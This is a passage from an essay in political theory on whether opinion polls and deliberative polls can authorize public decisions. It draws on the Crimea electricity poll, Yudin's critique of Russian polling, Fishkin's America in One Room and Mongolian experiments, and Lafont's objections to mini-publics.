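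The argument about campaigns is only partly convincing, because a poll on abortion in a country that has debated it for decades may have more public argument behind it than an election that turned on a scandal. Campaigns do let people know that a decision is coming, though, which gives them a reason to listen and speak up. A pollster can ask without warning about payments for kidneys, even if the country has never debated them.

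A more important difference is what happens after the vote. Someone who tried to govern by the three polls on taxes, services and the budget would have to disappoint one of the majorities, and she couldn't work out which from the polls. If parliament debates the results and then chooses, the polls have informed its debate, but the budget's authority comes from parliament.

Referendums are a harder case for this reply. If the country put the three aims to voters as separate ballot measures on the same day, each would pass with two-thirds of the vote. Voting doesn't remove the problem, so a defender of binding referendums has to rely on authorization and equal standing, or let the legislature reconcile the results.

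Parliaments also reason badly. Members vote as their party tells them to, and a government may cut taxes and insist that growth will cover the cost. But the government makes that claim in public, and its opponents can check it against the next year's accounts. James Fishkin's deliberative poll tries to bring some of this argument into polling by having respondents discuss an issue before they answer.

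### Accepting a decision that went the other way

AI researchers have recently tried to show people on the losing side why others disagree with them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied "losers' consent," which is the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the outcome as fair. They recruited 181 crowd-workers in the United States. About half had taken part in a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. In a separate session, everyone voted on three proposals:

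- a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour
- the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality
- a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones

About half of the participants, including some who had been interviewed, then explored a chart of interviewees. A language model had estimated from each transcript how much the person would support the proposal, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. Participants had to open the profiles of at least three people with different views, where they could read excerpts and listen to recordings about experiences behind those views. The other participants went straight from voting to the result.

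The researchers arranged for every vote to go against the participant's own choice, and they selected the people on the chart so that average support matched the result. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a group mostly against it, while opponents saw a group mostly in favor.

Among participants who had not done the interview, the chart raised understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77 standard deviations and trust in it by 0.71. It had smaller and less certain effects on willingness to comply (0.34) and on feeling heard (0.29). Their support for the policies hardly changed, so they became more willing to accept a defeat without being persuaded that the other side was right.

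The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also seemed to weaken the chart's effect on trust, from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The researchers separately recruited the participants who gave no interview, so comparing them with the interviewees is less secure than comparing people who saw the chart with people who did not.

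Answering an interviewer's questions for 45 minutes is still only reporting one's views, and it did less for trust than seeing and hearing other people's views. The study couldn't determine whether the trust came from seeing people's reasons or from seeing how support was distributed, because the chart showed both. Some participants said they trusted the process because they could see how people had voted. Another, who had both done the interview and seen the chart, complained that the only explanation for a decision was that a majority supported it. "That's not a reason," said this participant, who asked whether the policy would be good for business.

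All of these results concern perceived legitimacy. The participants came to trust a decision that nobody had made, because of a majority that the researchers had assembled. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers selected whose profiles to show so that each participant would be in the minority. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, though one of them stopped worrying after hearing their own voice among the recordings. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but a government could use the same method to win acceptance for a ban it had already chosen, by showing each opponent a majority selected to support it. People might then obey more willingly, but the government would have no more right to impose the ban than before.

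## Accountability: who answers for a poll result

If a ban on paying kidney donors led to a longer waiting list and an illegal trade, patients would want someone to answer for it. The health minister could point to the 62 percent of poll respondents who thought payment was wrong. But those respondents are anonymous and each spent a few minutes on the telephone, and patients cannot question them or make them reconsider.

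### Reasons, sanctions and reversal

Pitkin treated accountability as the counterpart of authorization, since it comes at the end, when a representative has to answer for what he did. She thought neither covers what he should do in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists who write about elected officials still tend to treat both as essential.

In a later work, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it an official is only supplying information.

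Accountability therefore has three parts: officials must give reasons, they can face sanctions, and someone can reverse their decisions. Bovens counts reversal among the consequences, since some forums can block or amend an actor's decisions. It deserves separate treatment because sanctions and reversal can each occur without the other. A parliament might dismiss the health minister but leave the ban in place, which would not help the patients, or a court might strike down the ban while the minister keeps her job.

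Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which comes after a decision, from responsiveness and consultation, which feed people's wishes into it beforehand. So a poll taken before the ban can't make anyone accountable for it, however accurate the poll is. A poll taken a year later might show that 70 percent regret the ban, which is closer to a judgment. The respondents still couldn't question the minister, but Bovens accepts that consequences can be informal, and bad ratings can damage a politician. How much damage they do depends on whether her rivals can use them to remove her.

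### From the respondent to the minister

A poll respondent does not have to justify her answer to anyone. She can give it carelessly and change her mind the next day. This is reasonable, because her answer does not decide anything and anonymity makes it easier for her to be honest.

The polling firm answers to its client, who can refuse to pay for bad work or hire a competitor. It may also answer to other pollsters for its methods, since a professional body can criticize or expel a member. But even a strict professional body would judge only how well the firm measured opinion. If the sample was sound and the interviewers read the questions correctly, the firm has done its job, whatever a minister then does with the results.

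The client may have to answer to someone, as a newspaper does to its owners or a ministry to parliament, but not to the respondents or to the population they stand for. If the client misrepresents their views, they have no right to a correction. The minister, who may also be the client, answers for the ban to parliament, the courts and eventually the voters. She would answer to all of them even without a poll, so the poll makes no one else accountable for the ban.

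### What the client controls

Verba worried about the client choosing the subject of a poll. The client also decides whether to ask at all, how to word the questions, whom to count, whether to publish the results and whether to act on them.

Leaving a question out can matter as much as wording it badly. Trudolyubov (2016) observed in *Falsified support* that the Kremlin did not ask Russians what they were prepared to pay for housing and utilities, what exchange rate they preferred or how much doctors should earn. Clients can also choose which results to publish. Denis Volkov of the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, wrote that government pollsters mainly publish findings that support the authorities, and that anyone who orders a poll behaves this way (summarized in Goble, 2016, *Putin’s Real Abuse of Polling Not in Reported Results, Volkov Says*).

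A client can mislead the public like this even if every poll is honest. Say that 48 percent of adults favor the ban and the ministry commissions five polls of 1,000 people each. Through sampling error alone, each poll has about a 10 percent chance of showing a majority in favor. The chance that at least one of the five will do so is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The ministry can publish that one, describe its method truthfully and not mention the other four. If it also tries different wordings, its chances improve further.

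The freedom to ignore results is more damaging to a claim that a poll has bound someone. A company that agrees to arbitration has to pay when the arbitrator rules against it. If its contract let it ignore any ruling it disliked, it would pay only when it was willing to. A minister who says that the 62 percent left her no choice is in the same position. Had 62 percent opposed the ban, she could have ordered another poll or said that public opinion was only one consideration, and then imposed the ban anyway, so the poll didn't bind her.

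An official may have good reason to follow some polls and reject others, since some are badly worded and others concern rights that a majority shouldn't decide. Under the weak claim, she can do this honestly by explaining which results she rejected and why, but she then has to defend the ban as her own decision. The same applies to an AI developer such as OpenAI, which reviewed survey results internally before deciding which to adopt. An official who wants a poll to bind her could promise beforehand to accept either result and let someone else write the question, though the promise would mean little if she could break it without consequence.

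### The secret ballot and the next election

Voters are unaccountable too, because the ballot is secret and nobody can punish them for choosing badly. John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot partly because he thought a vote was a power over other people that its holder should exercise in public.

In Bovens's terms, the government is the actor and voters are the forum it answers to. If every forum also had to answer to another forum, the chain of accountability would never end. Poll respondents, like voters, give their views in secret, but no official has to answer to them.

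This doesn't fully meet Mill's point, because voters also choose who will govern, and nobody answers for that choice. The best defence of this arrangement is that voters can vote out a government that proves corrupt, and politicians know this from their first day in office. Referendums are weaker in this respect, because a majority can make a bad law and leave nobody to dismiss for it, although a later parliament or a second referendum may be able to repeal it.

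An elected minister who follows polls still faces the next election, so governing with the help of polls need not be unaccountable. But the accountability comes from the election, which she would face even if she had never seen a poll. The poll may even weaken that accountability if she persuades voters that her policy was their idea. The election also holds her accountable only if voters can remove her, which in some countries they can't.

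### Crimea's electricity contract

Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine supplied at least 70 percent of the peninsula's electricity, according to Euronews' *Which country will supply Crimea with electricity* (2015). In November 2015 an attack on pylons cut off the supply and caused a two-week blackout. The supply contract was due to expire at the end of the year, and Ukraine would agree to a new one only if it described Crimea as Ukrainian territory.

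On December 31, Russia's energy minister, Alexander Novak, announced that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an urgent poll in Crimea and in Sevastopol, a city on the peninsula that Russia administers separately. TASS's *Poll will be held before signing contract with Ukraine on electricity supplies*, a report by the Russian state news agency, gives the two questions that Novak read out:

- Did people support a commercial contract with Ukraine for electricity if it stated that Crimea and Sevastopol were part of Ukraine?
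- Were they ready for "temporary difficulties" from "minor disruptions" to the supply over the next three to four months?

VTsIOM, a state-owned polling agency, telephoned 2,525 people in Crimea and 500 in Sevastopol on New Year's Eve and New Year's Day. It reported that 93.2 percent opposed the contract and about 6 percent supported it, while 94 percent were ready for temporary difficulties and 5.4 percent were not. *Following New Year's survey in Crimea, Kremlin says no to more electricity* (Meduza, 2016) reports how the agency's director, Valery Fyodorov, answered critics of the timing. He said the agency had called between 2 and 7 p.m. on the first day and between 10:30 a.m. and 3 p.m. on the second, and that there was no record of any drunk respondents.

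These figures come from an Interfax report in Kyiv Post, *Kremlin spokesman says Russia unlikely to sign Ukrainian version of contract*, which also shows that the Kremlin used the preliminary results the same day Fyodorov presented them. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Putin had wanted to know what Crimeans thought before deciding, and that he would very probably refuse to sign on Ukraine's terms. The governor of Sevastopol treated the poll, which was about electricity, as further evidence of support for the annexation, saying that the city had reaffirmed the choice it made in 2014, according to Interfax's *Kyiv has fully lost Crimean market* (2016).

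Fyodorov told The Moscow Times' *What Do Russians Really Think?* that his agency, VTsIOM, had not written the questions and had warned against the phrasing of the second one. The client ignored the warning, and Fyodorov called such conflicts common. He didn't think they discredited the work, because he cared about how a pollster carried out a poll, not who ordered it. That is a fair defense of the calls his interviewers made, but it leaves the questions to a client who ignored the agency's advice about them.

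"Minor" turned out to be an understatement. On January 3, Crimea had 930 megawatts of electricity and needed 1,350, a shortfall of 31 percent, according to Russian emergencies ministry figures in the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Stops Power Supply to Russian-Annexed Crimea*. The questions also left out other options. Peskov said the situation would change if Ukraine dropped its clause about Crimea's status, but nobody asked Crimeans how hard Russia should bargain for that, or how many hours a day they could manage without power.

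There is some evidence that Putin had made up his mind before the poll. Interfax's *Putin orders resumption of coal supplies to Ukraine* (2015) reports that three weeks earlier he told his ministers to give Ukraine advance notice of when Crimea would stop needing its electricity. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Russian news report from the same day that he had told the government not to sign a new contract. Novak said of Ukraine's wording, "We cannot agree to this phrase," before VTsIOM had announced any results. Volkov doubted that anyone could have organized such a poll overnight during a holiday without planning it. Russia had at least rejected the wording before it learned what Crimeans thought of it, though none of this proves that Peskov's account was false.

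Volkov also thought the figures were probably genuine, because they matched other recent surveys in Crimea. He objected that the authorities had staged a poll whose result they already knew. Even if 93 percent of Crimeans sincerely rejected the contract, someone whose heating failed in February would have struggled to hold anyone responsible, because the Kremlin could say that Crimeans had chosen this themselves. Trudolyubov says that when leaders present every decision as the people's own, a critic has to condemn everyone, and nobody is accountable. A Crimean who regretted her answer also couldn't order a second poll, and the next presidential election was more than two years away.

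### Yudin on polls as acclamation

Grigory Yudin, a Russian sociologist and political philosopher, argues that the authorities regularly use polls in this way. *Replacing Democracy with Numbers*, his 2019 essay published by the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia, describes a two-step method. Pollsters first conduct a private survey, which the authorities use to find questions that will get high approval. The pollsters then ask those questions in a second poll and publicize the result. Yudin says the main polling agencies cooperate because they depend on government contracts.

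His earliest example is from March 2014, when pollsters questioned 48,590 people across Russia just after Russian troops had occupied Crimea, and 86 percent agreed that "Crimea is Russia." A referendum would have revealed the plan to annex the peninsula, whereas pollsters could wait until the soldiers were in place.

Yudin doesn't think elections are inherently democratic, either. He writes that the Russian authorities bar serious critics from running and rig the count. In *Do Russians Support Putin?*, Yudin (2022) argues that elections and polls in Russia both work by acclamation, in which people approve a decision their leader has already made. If he is right, replacing the Crimean poll with a vote under the same conditions would have made nobody more accountable, because voters can use an election to punish a leader only when an opposition is able to win.

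Some of Yudin's opponents reply that Russians really do support their president. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022), in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, tested whether respondents were hiding their views out of fear. They randomly divided a national sample into two groups. One group saw a list of three politicians, and the other saw the same list with Putin added. Respondents said how many they supported, but not which ones, so an interviewer usually couldn't tell what anyone thought of Putin. In January 2015 the average was 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 percent supported him, close to the 86 percent who said so when asked directly.

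When Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, support for Putin was 9 to 23 points lower in the list experiments than in direct answers. The gap could reflect fear, but the method itself may have produced low figures. A similar list put support for Fidel Castro at 34 percent, compared with 56 percent when people were asked directly, and Russians had little reason to lie about Castro. Frye and colleagues remain broadly confident in their 2015 results but are much less certain about the later ones.

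In *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning*, Yudin (2024) replies that lying is not the main problem, because many Russians avoid politics and have no settled view to hide. He argues that an American who disapproves of the president can approve of a rival, but Russians see no alternative, so they hear a question about approval of Putin as a request to show loyalty. He cites research by Graeme Robertson that links approval of Putin to beliefs such as the idea that any other government would be worse.

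List experiments can't settle this dispute, because a resigned citizen and an enthusiastic one would both count Putin among the politicians they support. The dispute also matters less for accountability than it may seem, because even if 81 percent of Russians sincerely admired Putin in 2015, they would have needed some way to remove him once they stopped. Yudin told The Moscow Times that in a democracy power changes hands after ratings fall, while in Russia a fall in the ratings would mean that power had already changed hands. Yury Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow, was supposedly popular until he lost his post in 2010, and his ratings collapsed within weeks.

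The pro-Kremlin commentator Alexei Chadaev defends the system by arguing that Putin's rule is authoritarian on the surface but democratic in nature, according to a blog of the Kennan Institute, a research center on Russia and its region. He asked his students to find decisions by Putin that went against majority opinion in the polls, and they found only the moratorium on the death penalty. Trudolyubov disputes the count, citing new road tolls for trucks and a reform that replaced social benefits with cash. Even if the count were correct, it could include only issues that pollsters had asked about, and it would show that Putin follows public opinion, which a ruler can stop doing whenever he likes. Nikolay Petrov, a scholar of Russia's regions, told the Kennan Institute that polls give the Kremlin feedback but are "not as binding as election results."

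In May 2019 the residents of Yekaterinburg refused to be polled. The Orthodox Church wanted to build a cathedral in a popular park, and protesters had torn down the fence around the site. Putin suggested a poll. According to Yudin's essay for PONARS Eurasia, residents reported that a large survey was already under way before he spoke, which is some of the best evidence for the secret first step. The protesters demanded a referendum instead, so that every citizen could take part and the public could control the wording and the count. They didn't get one, but the governor and then the mayor, who had both called the matter settled, announced that the cathedral would not be built in the park.

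## Deliberative polling as a partial remedy

The protesters in Yekaterinburg wanted public control of the wording and the count, but even with that control, respondents would still have answered alone. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, first described a remedy, the deliberative poll, in 1988. A random sample of people fills in a questionnaire, spends a weekend studying and discussing the issues, and fills in the same questionnaire again.

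Fishkin starts from the fact that most people have little reason to study public questions. A woman who spends a month reading about pension finance will still have one opinion among millions, so she may sensibly spend the month on something else. Political scientists call this "rational ignorance." In a discussion group of a dozen people, her opinion carries more weight, the others expect her to give reasons, and someone has already collected the information.

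### From the first questionnaire to the second

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how the method works:

1. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal.
2. A polling organization draws a stratified random sample, which means that it divides the population into groups, such as regions or age bands, and draws people from each. They answer the first questionnaire before they see any of the materials.
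3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend, and the organizers randomly assign people to small groups. Moderators try to make sure that each group covers the competing arguments, and they give no hint of their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which it puts to panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.
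6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the materials or joining the discussions.

A deliberative poll is one kind of mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population and brought together to discuss a public question. Many other kinds aim at a joint recommendation. The citizens' assembly in British Columbia, for example, had about 160 members, who met over successive weekends until they reached a recommendation. Participants in Fishkin's deliberative polls never vote or raise their hands, and they answer the final questionnaire confidentially, so they have less reason to go along with their group.

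Sending people the briefing would be much cheaper than flying them to a hotel. But when researchers tested the parts of the process separately in earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

### What the second answers show

Fishkin claims that the second questionnaire shows what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and opportunity to consider it under good conditions. Those conditions are balanced information, civil discussion with people who hold other views, and a chance to question competing experts.

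A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if everyone deliberated. Similarly, a trainer who coaches 500 randomly selected adults for a year can learn how fit the population would be if everyone trained, but this doesn't make the population fitter. A deliberative poll therefore doesn't predict the next ordinary poll, and the two can both be accurate even when they disagree.

The claim holds only if the sample still resembles the population after some people have declined to give up a weekend. Landa and Pevnick's worry about who agrees to serve in a randomly selected assembly applies here too. The claim also requires that the discussions, rather than something in the news, changed people's answers. Organizers can partly test both assumptions by comparing participants with the population and with a control group. It is harder to show that the conditions were good, because someone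 has to decide which arguments belong in the briefing. No one can check the result against an election either, since the whole public never deliberates in this way.

### America in One Room

In September 2019 Fishkin's team held a deliberative poll called America in One Room. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters, who met at a hotel near Dallas from Thursday to Sunday. All but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 registered voters did not attend. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

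Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans the other, and most supporters of each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme. During the weekend the average ratings of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26. These are five examples:

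| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 to 2.39 | 7.05 to 4.72 | 3.75 to 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 to 9.25 | 4.64 to 6.11 | 4.10 to 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 to 6.34 | 3.26 to 2.57 | 5.05 to 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 to 3.51 | 2.68 to 1.35 | 4.14 to 2.16 |
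| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 to 8.56 | 4.24 to 6.15 | 2.92 to 2.41 |

The parties did not always move toward each other. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the midpoint, but Republicans moved more than twice as far toward them. Both parties turned against the bond for newborns, and the gap shrank because Democratic support fell from 62 to 21 percent. On a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap widened slightly, from 4.59 to 4.98.

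The control group hardly changed, so news events probably didn't cause the shifts. To estimate the effect of the weekend, the researchers subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. For example, everyone rated how warmly they felt toward each party. Among participants, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.49 to 32.56, while among Democrats in the control group it slipped from 21.75 to 21.06. The estimated effect is:

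(32.56 − 19.49) − (21.06 − 21.75) = 13.07 + 0.69 = 13.76

By the researchers' count, participants moved significantly closer together than the control group on 20 of the 26 proposals. A later account of the project, Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, reports significant depolarization on all 26, but in the 2021 results that is true only of party supporters who started at 0 or 10. People at the ends of the scale can only move inward, so some of them would drift toward the middle without any discussion. The same limit applied to their counterparts in the control group, though, and the difference between the groups was still significant on all 26.

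Participants became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees, which raises a question about balance. The arguments on that side may have been better, or the briefing and the speakers may have presented them more effectively. Over 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is good evidence that the moderators were neutral, but participants can't easily notice an argument that the organizers left out. Opinion on the economy moved to the right, which makes a consistent political slant less likely.

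### Ten months and a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups until after the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average on the immigration proposals fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Their average on the economic proposals rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

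Fishkin and colleagues don't think this harms the method as a way of consulting the public. They say officials can treat participants' views soon after deliberation as a recommendation, and that memories naturally fade afterwards. A jury's verdict also stands even if the jurors have forgotten most of the evidence a year later. But a verdict ends a trial, while a government has to keep enforcing its policy among people who never heard the arguments. By then, the participants may oppose it again too.

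The weekend seemed to have a more lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent in the control group. A 15-point difference in support for Biden would be a remarkable effect for a single weekend a year earlier.

However, the two groups differed from the start. The control group's average score was 0.33 points more conservative, which is more than the 0.27 points participants moved over the weekend. The share of people with no education beyond high school was also 11 percentage points higher in the control group.

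The researchers adjusted for such differences by using the control group to build a model that predicted votes from what people had said before the event. The model worked well for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among people with scores between 3 and 5, who were slightly left of center. The researchers estimate that the shift in policy views made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, and about 6 points more likely in that middle group. The weekend may have influenced votes in other ways, but the raw difference of 15 points probably exaggerates its effect.

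Participants also followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, and ten months after the event they were more likely to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. These changes could make people better citizens without adding to the democratic authority of the opinions they gave in Dallas.

### Discussions run by software

Flights and hotel rooms make a deliberative poll expensive, so Stanford researchers have built an online platform where groups of ten or twelve people talk by video while software moderates. By 2024 random samples in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States had used it, with up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. Meta is among the companies that have sponsored such forums. Persuasion reports that later projects on climate change and democratic reform reproduced the depolarization of 2019. It also reports that the 2021 climate project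 affected how participants voted in the midterm elections a year later.

In one evaluation, participants rated the automated moderator about as highly as human ones. Such ratings show that participants were satisfied with the discussion, but not whether the software gave each side a fair hearing, because someone may not know that the best argument for her side never came up. Researchers could check this better by comparing transcripts with the arguments in the briefing. Software also makes it cheaper for a sponsor to run several deliberative polls and publish only the one it likes, as the ministry could do with its five ordinary polls on paying kidney donors.

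### Polls that reached governments

In 2011 Japan's government was considering replacing its pension system, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners, with individual investment funds. By Fishkin's account, 69 percent of participants in a deliberative poll supported the funds before deliberating and 29 percent did afterwards, once they understood that each worker would bear the investment risk. Support grew for raising the consumption tax to pay for the existing system. The government knew about these results and later took a similar course, though it may have had other reasons.

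Electric utilities in Texas used deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 to help plan their energy supply. More participants came to think that renewable energy and energy efficiency were worth higher bills. The polls contributed to a state requirement for more renewable power, and Texas later got an unusually large share of its electricity from wind.

The link between poll and policy is easier to trace in Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia. In December 2015, 317 residents spent two days discussing 14 infrastructure projects that had emerged from years of public meetings. Their support for eight of the projects changed significantly. The city then included all 14 in its Action Plan, in the participants' final order of priority, with better heating for schools at the top. A 2016 resolution made the plan legally binding.

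The resolution, not the 317 residents, gave the plan its legal force. But the residents' ranking was more useful to the city than 14 separate approval ratings would have been, because officials would have known which projects to build first if money had run short.

### A place in Mongolian law

The Ulaanbaatar poll led Mongolia's parliament to pass a Law on Deliberative Polling in February 2017. The law requires a deliberative poll on any constitutional amendment before parliament may consider it. Eight neutral people with backgrounds in research, business or nongovernmental organizations oversee the process. They draw up the questionnaire, choose the experts and report the results to parliament. A professional survey organization must select the participants, and the law sets standards for sample size and attendance.

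The first poll under the law took place in April 2017. Interviewers questioned 1,515 people from households across the country. The organizers invited 785 of them to the Government Palace in Ulaanbaatar, and 669 (85 percent) came. That rate is far higher than the 6 percent response rate of Pew's telephone surveys a year later, partly because everyone invited to the palace had already agreed to an interview.

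Answers to 10 of the 18 questions changed significantly. Support fell most for adding a second chamber to parliament and for ending the direct election of the president. Each proposal had the backing of one of the two main parties, but parliament included neither in the amendments it passed in November 2019. The poll therefore probably influenced what parliament left out.

The Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before parliament decides on an amendment, but the poll doesn't itself authorize the amendment. This satisfies Baderin's three conditions for research that helps to honor what people decide. The results go to the decision-makers, participants can know this before they answer, and the questions concern the amendments that parliament may consider. The law also keeps the politicians who will vote on the amendments from controlling the questions.

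### The filter and the mirror

Some democratic theorists would go further and let a mini-public make the decision itself. Lafont (2017) rejects this step in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*. Supporters of this step claim that deliberation filters raw opinions into considered ones and that a random sample mirrors the people. Lafont argues that they cannot use either claim to justify the power to decide without giving up the other.

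If a mini-public should decide because its judgments are better, that doesn't explain why it has to resemble the population. A panel deciding on payment for kidneys might do better with a few foreign transplant surgeons, or without members whose relatives are waiting for a transplant. Courts exclude biased jurors for this reason, and they don't try to make juries resemble the town. Appealing to better judgment also weakens the case for elections, because if opinions formed without deliberation deserve no special weight, it is hard to see why everyone should vote.

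The other defense is that people should trust participants because participants are like them. Lafont accepts that participants are like the public before the discussions start. But the event is meant to change what they think, and once it has, their views are no longer those of the public. She cites the political theorist John Parkinson, who points out that by the end participants resemble experts more than ordinary citizens.

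Even if a mini-public perfectly represented the whole population, its results would not show each person what she would think after deliberating. A Democrat in Ohio who favors the bond for newborns and did not take part might hear that support among Democrats who deliberated in Dallas fell from 62 to 21 percent. If nobody switched the other way, about a third of the original supporters kept their view after hearing the same arguments as the rest. She can't tell whether she would have been one of them. She could read the materials and make up her own mind, but then, as Lafont says, she would be trusting herself and not the mini-public.

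Lafont concludes that participants who claimed to speak for the people after deliberating could become "the ultimate usurpers." It is easier to doubt politicians who make this claim because they are visibly unlike most citizens, whereas participants in a mini-public started out just like everyone else. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) compares the idea that such participants represent other citizens to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

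Lafont also thinks that handing a decision to a mini-public may not work for long. The political theorist Philip Pettit worried that politicians could exploit a horrific crime to win support for harsh sentences that make nobody safer, so he proposed that a commission of experts and members of the public oversee sentencing. Lafont replies that the rest of the public would be as easy to manipulate as before. She thinks European politicians can't bring back the death penalty because most Europeans firmly reject it, not because a commission stops them. The example shows that settled opinion is a good defense, but it doesn't show that public debate has to come before a change in the law, since opinion may also settle afterward.

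### Fishkin's reply

Fishkin himself wrote that a deliberative poll leaves most of the population untouched. Lafont quotes the passage and calls this precisely the problem. Fishkin replies that it is "precisely the solution." He argues that people who have not deliberated are likely to be inattentive, and that a government relying on ordinary polls will mostly hear their impressions of headlines. Since both kinds of poll leave out nearly everyone, he thinks a government should listen to the one whose participants have thought about the question.

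He compares the choice between an ordinary poll and a deliberative one to the choice between a jury's votes before and after a trial. Nobody would convict on the first vote, which is a good reason to prefer the deliberative poll when the two conflict. But jurors can send someone to prison because the law gives them that power, not because they show what the town would have thought. The comparison therefore supports using deliberation to filter opinion, but not the claim that the result mirrors what the public would think if it deliberated.

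Fishkin also denies that other citizens would have to defer blindly. In the Japanese case, anyone could see that participants had changed their minds because of the investment risk, and could judge whether that was a good reason. Some of Lafont's other critics add that people defer to others all the time, and can judge for themselves whom to trust and how far. Lafont has answered by distinguishing political, reflective and informational blind deference. Relying on others for information is less troubling than having no say. For example, a patient may trust a laboratory to test her blood and still want to decide for herself about the operation.

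Fishkin thinks that familiar institutions can combine any two of political equality, deliberation and mass participation, but usually lose the third. Elections involve little deliberation, and deliberative polls lack mass participation. His most ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 he and Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, when citizens would be paid to gather in groups of about 500, discuss the issues in smaller groups and question politicians.

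If everyone took part in a country with 250 million adults, the holiday would need 500,000 such gatherings and about 21 million groups of twelve, far more than the 104 groups that the Stanford platform had handled by 2024. Fishkin hopes that automated moderators will make this affordable, but many people might prefer to spend the holiday on leisure. If the holiday worked, it would meet Lafont's objection, because nobody would have to obey a conclusion others reached in a discussion they had no chance to join.

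The disagreement between Lafont and Fishkin depends on what "deciding" means. Lafont objects to arrangements in which officials adopt a mini-public's recommendation without citizens having to ratify it, for instance in an election or a referendum. Fishkin asks whether Mongolia broke this rule when parliament adopted some of the changes considered in a deliberative poll. Parliament was free to refuse them and its members had to face the voters, so the poll was arguably only advisory. Lafont's objection is much stronger against a law that bound parliament to the result.

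### Using a deliberative poll to start an argument

Lafont would keep mini-publics but have them address the public rather than mainly politicians, according to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the book in which she developed her view. They could help people sort through a mass of information and spot fake news.

One use Lafont proposes for deliberative polls is to challenge an established majority. Suppose 62 percent of the public want to ban payment for kidneys, but a deliberative poll ends with 60 percent against the ban. Dialysis patients who oppose the ban could already say that the majority is wrong, but now they could add that most of a representative sample came to agree with them after studying the question. Lafont values this evidence because, like the majority's own claim, it rests on numbers. She thinks civil society groups could use it in legal challenges as well as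 in political campaigns.

Supporters of the ban would then have to explain what the participants had misunderstood, or what the briefing had left out. Lafont insists that the public should not treat the result as authoritative. It gives people a reason to reconsider the question, and they may still want the ban afterwards. On this proposal, disagreement between the participants and the wider public is an advantage, since participants who agreed with everyone else would have nothing to challenge.

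The proposal works only if people pay attention, and a deliberative poll has to compete for news coverage with parties and campaigners who are much better at getting it. Calm discussion also makes a duller story than conflict. Fishkin adds that Lafont's own account of democracy relies heavily on the right to challenge laws in court, which very few citizens use. Court judgments affect people who never sue, much as a deliberative poll affects people who don't take part. But those people still have the right to sue, whereas they can join a deliberative poll only if they are invited.

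### The four requirements

On the four qualities usually credited to democratic decisions, a deliberative poll does much better for its participants than for the rest of the public.

| Requirement | Participants | Everyone else | Where the rest must come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Not met | Not met | A law, and an elected body that adopts the result |
| Equal standing | Largely met | An equal chance of selection at best | Elections open to all |
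| Public reasoning | Largely met | Met only if the arguments reach them | The press, parties and public debate |
| Accountability | Not met | Not met | Parliament, courts and elections |

Participants in a deliberative poll think harder than ordinary respondents, but their answers have the same role. Under Mongolia's law, participants know their answers will go to parliament, so they knowingly help inform a decision, but an amendment still takes effect through parliament's vote. A law could make their answers binding, but it would then have to be justified to people who wanted to vote themselves.

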